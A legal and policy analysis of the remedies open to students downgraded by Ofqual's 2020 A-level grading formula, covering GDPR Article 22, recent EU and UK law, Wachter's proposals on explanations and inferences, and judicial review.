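In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed part of the loophole. In case C-634/21, a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the agency would escape Article 22, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The court also confirmed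 that Article 22 is a ban in principle, which people do not have to invoke individually.

The judgment would have weakened Ofqual's suggestion that the model merely supported decisions by others, because the exam boards drew on its output at least as strongly as a bank draws on a credit score. It would also have weakened an argument that universities made the decision that mattered, because they rely heavily on grades.

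The SCHUFA ruling would not have settled whether the teachers' rankings took the grades outside Article 22. Nobody in the case disputed that SCHUFA's score came from automated processing, so the court did not have to decide how much human judgment in the inputs would change the answer. SCHUFA's score also described one person, while Ofqual's formula produced a distribution of grades for a school, which gave individual results only when combined with the rankings. The ruling also came after the UK had left the EU's legal system, so British courts may consider it but do not have to follow it.

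### The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

The UK government consulted in 2021 on removing Article 22, the plan that Prospect criticised. Parliament instead replaced it, through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's version of the GDPR, which have been in force since 5 February 2026.

Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

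This wording would make it harder to rely on the exam boards' sign-off, because checking a subject's overall results is not meaningful involvement in deciding one student's grade. Ofqual could still argue that ranking a student is meaningful involvement. A critic could reply that the ranking was an input, and that no human took part in "the taking of the decision" that followed. That reply seems right for large classes, but a court could reasonably disagree. Ofqual would no doubt also repeat that it had profiled only schools.

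However, students would gain less from winning, because the Act lifts the general ban and keeps tight restrictions mainly for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Ofqual said it had processed such data to test the model for bias, but the formula did not use them. An exam regulator could therefore automate grades today without a specific law authorising it, provided students received information about the decisions and could make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Those safeguards would still be a heavy burden to provide if many of the students who received the roughly 281,000 lowered grades used them at once.

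### EU proposals to amend Article 22

The European Commission also proposed revising the article in November 2025, as part of a package of amendments to EU digital laws known as the Digital Omnibus. The draft would replace the phrase about a right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed only in the three existing cases of contract, legal authorisation and consent. It would also let a contract justify automation even if a human could have taken the decision.

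The outcome for the 2020 grades would be much the same under this draft as under the current article. The change on contracts would not help a public body that had no contract with the students, legal authorisation would still require safeguards, and the word "solely" would remain in the text.

The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their negotiating position. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported the next day that talks could begin once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. White's summary covers the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22, so it does not show whether the governments accepted the Commission's wording.

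## What remedies a downgraded student had, and what Wachter proposes

Students who were downgraded on 13 August 2020 needed better grades within days, because universities were already filling their places. The official ways to get a better grade were either too slow or closed to most students.

### Appeals, mock results and complaints

Only schools could appeal. A school could argue that the calculation had used the wrong data or that an exam board had made an administrative error in issuing the results, as Cuthbert (2020) explained in *A-Levels 2020*, a guide for students and parents. On 6 August Ofqual added the example of a school whose students were so strong or weak that they fell outside its recent pattern of results, but it expected such appeals to be rare. Cuthbert objected that this still gave no grounds for appeal to a student whom the model had graded unfairly in an otherwise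 typical class.

The school had no grounds to appeal for the student ranked eighth in the class of 50, because the data and the arithmetic were both correct. In Scotland, by contrast, appeals were free and schools could ask for a review based on evidence of a student's performance.

Just before results day, the government said schools could also appeal if a student had done better in a mock exam than the model's grade, according to ITPro's *UK gov's "unfair" A-Level algorithm faces several legal challenges*. An A in a mock might have helped the eighth student. But the pandemic had disrupted many mocks, and students still depended on their school to appeal for them.

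Students could prove themselves only by sitting the exam in the autumn. That probably meant taking a gap year, and Cuthbert warned that some universities were refusing to defer places to 2021.

Complaints were no faster. A student could ask the school for the teacher's grade and perhaps the ranking, but the school had a month to reply. The ICO was telling people to go to the exam boards first. Williams's *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* describes the steps after an ICO decision as a tribunal and ultimately judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. No student could have completed this process before the start of term.

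### The threatened lawsuits

Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on technology, backed a challenge by Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old at a comprehensive school in west London. Lawyers first wrote to Ofqual on 12 August, the day before the results. Foxglove called for a free appeal that students could bring themselves and for more weight on teachers' grades, according to its press release in Statewatch's *UK: Legal action threatened over algorithm used to grade teenagers' exams* (2020).

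According to Monckton Chambers, a letter two days later argued that the algorithm conflicted with Ofqual's statutory objectives, that its results were irrational and arbitrary, and that it broke data protection rules on profiling, automated decisions and bias. ITPro also reported a claim of discrimination under the Equality Act. Jo Maugham, director of the Good Law Project, another campaign group, planned a separate case about the unfairness of the system and its limited appeals. Andy Burnham, the mayor of Greater Manchester, was taking advice on a third case.

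The argument about Ofqual's duty to secure reliable qualifications looks promising, because the formula used no evidence of what the individual student knew. The discrimination claim would have needed better evidence on ethnicity than anyone had yet produced.

No court heard any of this before the reversal on 17 August. Williams notes that the Home Office had also abandoned an algorithm for sorting visa applications before a court could hear the challenge to it. The claimants got what they wanted in both cases, but neither case set a precedent.

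It is hard to say how much the lawyers' letters contributed to the reversal. Scotland had dropped its system on 11 August, about 250,000 people had signed a petition, and students were protesting outside Parliament. Two days before the reversal, Williamson still insisted there would be "no change".

Few people judged by an algorithm can create that kind of pressure. A-level students all got their results on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' grades and with friends' results at other schools. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *If you think the A levels algorithm was bad* (2020) pointed out that other systems affect people who are "less visible, and less vocal", and that it was hard to find out which systems public bodies were buying. Ofqual's model was simpler, yet some 12,000 consultation responses and a parliamentary inquiry had not stopped it, so openness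 about a plan does not guarantee that anyone will fix it in time.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter's proposals are meant for automated decisions in general. What they would have given an A-level student is therefore an inference.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different to change a decision. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and explains that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant doesn't need to know how the system works. The explanation is meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time.

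To find one, a program looks for an altered version of the person's data, x′, that produces the desired result while staying as close as possible to the real data, x. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring closeness like this:

**d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ**

The sum covers every feature k, such as income or age. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much people typically differ on that feature, so a given change counts for less where people vary widely. Minimising the sum also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

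They tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance test scores. For one Black student with a test score of 28, the smallest change that would have produced an average predicted grade was raising the score to 33.5 and changing the student's race to white. The student could not change race, but the result showed that the prediction depended on it.

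Explanations for the eighth-ranked student would have had the same character. Leaving aside any later movement in the national grade boundaries, they could have included the following:

- In seventh place, you would have received an A.
- If 12% of your school's past students had achieved an A or better, instead of 10%, you would have received an A. (The formula then gives 12% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%, or eight students.)
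- If your teacher had predicted an A*, you would still have received a B.
- At a school that entered three students a year, you would have received whatever grade your teacher gave you.

Readers can see from these four sentences what is wrong with the system, which most of them would not learn from Ofqual's technical report. But the student could not change the ranking or the results of people who had already left the school. The student also could not try again under the same model, since Ofqual had built it for one summer. Because the ranking allowed no ties, moving one student up to seventh place would have moved another down to eighth. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats variables as independent of one another.

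The explanation could have helped a student contest a mistake, such as a ranking that the school had entered wrongly. It would have arrived in time, because Wachter and colleagues recommend calculating explanations automatically. They also want people to have explanations whether or not a decision is "solely" automated, so Ofqual's argument about human involvement would not have mattered. But they concede that counterfactuals do not supply the statistical evidence needed to test a system for bias. The eighth student would have learned that the school's record affected the grade, but not whether ethnic minority students had lost out overall.

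EU law has since moved towards the proposal. In February 2025 the Court of Justice decided case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data to reach its result, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that an organisation might meet this requirement by telling people how far different data would have changed the outcome, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation.

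The judgment is flattering to Wachter but also awkward, because the court found a stronger right in the existing text of the GDPR than she and her colleagues had. They had argued that it entitled people only to general information about a system, and had offered counterfactuals as something organisations could provide beyond their legal duties.

An A-level student would still have had difficulty using this right. It concerns decisions covered by Article 22, so Ofqual would have repeated that teachers were involved. British courts also do not have to follow the ruling. Finally, the court had the person's own data in mind, whereas the eighth student lost an A because of other people's results.

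### The right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) turned from explaining decisions to justifying them. They worried about how the EU's Court of Justice had interpreted data protection rights. In a case about an exam candidate, the court had ruled that the right to correct personal data covered questions such as whether the script was complete, but not the examiner's reasoning. If courts read the GDPR's right to contest automated decisions in the same way, people could challenge incorrect data but not a bad method, and the right would be "an empty shell". Ofqual's appeals system had much the same defect.

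Their proposed right covers "high-risk" inferences. These include predictions that are hard to verify but that organisations use for important decisions. A grade for an exam that never took place is an extreme example, because nobody can ever check it. Before using such inferences, an organisation would have to justify three things, which for Ofqual would have meant the following:

- **The data:** why other students' past results were an acceptable basis for this student's grade.
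- **The inference:** why a forecast for a whole class was relevant to what one member of it deserved.
- **The reliability:** whether the method was accurate enough, given its uneven results in Ofqual's own test.

Under Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal, people could challenge an unreasonable inference after it was made. They also want the law to focus on what an organisation concludes about people, whatever kind of data it used. That would have dealt with Ofqual's claim that it had profiled schools, not candidates.

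This would have let the eighth student object to the cap itself instead of only receiving an explanation. Whether the objection would have succeeded depends on who decides what is reasonable. In Ofqual's consultation, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, just over half of respondents thought it fair to emphasise a school's record over its teachers' assessments, and a third thought it unfair. Ofqual could have cited that as evidence that its data were acceptable. It would have found reliability harder to defend, especially if it had had to publish its accuracy figures in the spring instead of on results day.

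A student who successfully challenged a calculated grade would not automatically have received an A. The only replacement available that August was the teacher's grade. The right Wachter proposes would require new rules and a broader reading of data protection law by the EU court.

### Wachter on the AI Act and liability

The EU's AI Act classifies many uses of AI in education as high-risk, including systems that evaluate what students have learned. Providers of such systems have to manage risks, check their data for bias and allow for human oversight. Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, argued that these duties are vague and that enforcement is weak. Providers of AI systems for education assess their own compliance and do not have to publish the assessment. If they follow the official technical standards, the law presumes that they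 comply, and industry representatives dominate the groups that write those standards.

Providers can also avoid the high-risk rules by concluding that their system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task. Systems that profile individuals do not qualify for this exemption, but a regulator that took Ofqual's position on human involvement and profiling could at least try to claim it.

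Wachter welcomed two late additions to the Act: a right to complain to a supervisory authority and a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions. Students could use both without going through their school, but neither guarantees a new grade.

Compensation looked even less likely. The revised Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. Wachter's examples of what it leaves out include "not being admitted to university". The proposed AI Liability Directive was potentially broader, but claimants would have had to prove fault. It also excluded cases where a human had played a part in the decision, so Ofqual's defence under Article 22 would have worked there too.

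Wachter recommends independent assessments, external audits, published test results, and a presumption that data are biased until the provider shows otherwise. Wachter wants liability law to let claimants win without proving fault and to recognise financial and intangible harm. Because money often cannot repair the damage, Wachter also proposes temporary bans, product recalls and compulsory redesign.

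Those last measures come closest to what students needed. Withdrawing the calculated grades on 17 August was effectively a recall, and it did more for the eighth student than damages could have done years later. An independent audit in June might have been even better, if the auditor could consider whether the cap was fair as well as whether Ofqual had calculated it correctly.

The European Commission has since dropped the AI Liability Directive, formally withdrawing it in October 2025 according to the website AI Standard of Care. The think tank CEPA warned in *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability* of "weak practical redress for many victims of AI" without credible EU rules. On Wachter's analysis, though, the directive would have done little for someone in the eighth student's position. The revised Product Liability Directive did become law and covers products that go on sale after 9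 December 2026.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties for education until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, the duties might not cover a model like Ofqual's, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, which is a fair description of the 2020 formula. The Act also does not govern English exams.

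### Getting the decision fixed

Lilian Edwards, one of the scholars who had questioned Ofqual's reading of Article 22, thought a right to an explanation was the wrong response to the grading crisis. "You want a remedy, you want it fixed," Edwards told *Wired*, as quoted in IIC's *Will grading problems cause an algorithm backlash?* (2020). Edwards had made a similar argument in 2017 with Michael Veale, another scholar of technology law.

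This objection is right about counterfactual explanations on their own. The eighth student could have understood the decision perfectly and still lost a university place. The objection is less damaging to Wachter's later work, in which she asks organisations to justify their methods in advance and regulators to force changes. However, most of those ideas need new legislation, and a student in August 2020 had to rely on the law at the time.

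Williams argues for judicial review, a remedy that already existed. A court can intervene if a public body applied a policy too rigidly, followed an unfair procedure, ignored something relevant or acted unreasonably, but not merely because it disagrees with the decision. Williams expects courts to examine whether a public body should have chosen a particular automated system. On that approach, the eighth student could have challenged the cap itself without arguing over the word "solely".

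It was uncertain how far judges would have gone. A year before the grading crisis, Cobbe (2019) found in *Administrative Law and the Machines of Government* that there was no clear understanding of how English administrative law would apply to automated decisions that used machine learning.

Downgraded students had one encouraging precedent. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of facial recognition, partly because the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not accept the supplier's commercial secrecy as an excuse. Ofqual would have been better able than the police to answer that complaint, since it knew exactly how its model worked and said it had tested the results for bias.

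Judicial review is also expensive, and a court that finds a decision unlawful normally tells the public body to make it again, so a judge would not have regraded students. But one claimant can stop a system that affects everybody, and the threat alone may have helped to do so in August 2020.

People can only challenge a system they know about. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is meant to help by having public bodies publish what their algorithmic tools do, what data they use and how humans are involved. Since 2024 the government has required central departments to follow it, and has been extending the requirement to other public bodies that deal directly with the public. The standard is a policy, so individuals cannot enforce it as they can data protection law.

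Such records would most help people affected by the less visible systems that worried the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. They would have added little for A-level students, who had over 300 pages from Ofqual on results day and still needed someone to change their grades.
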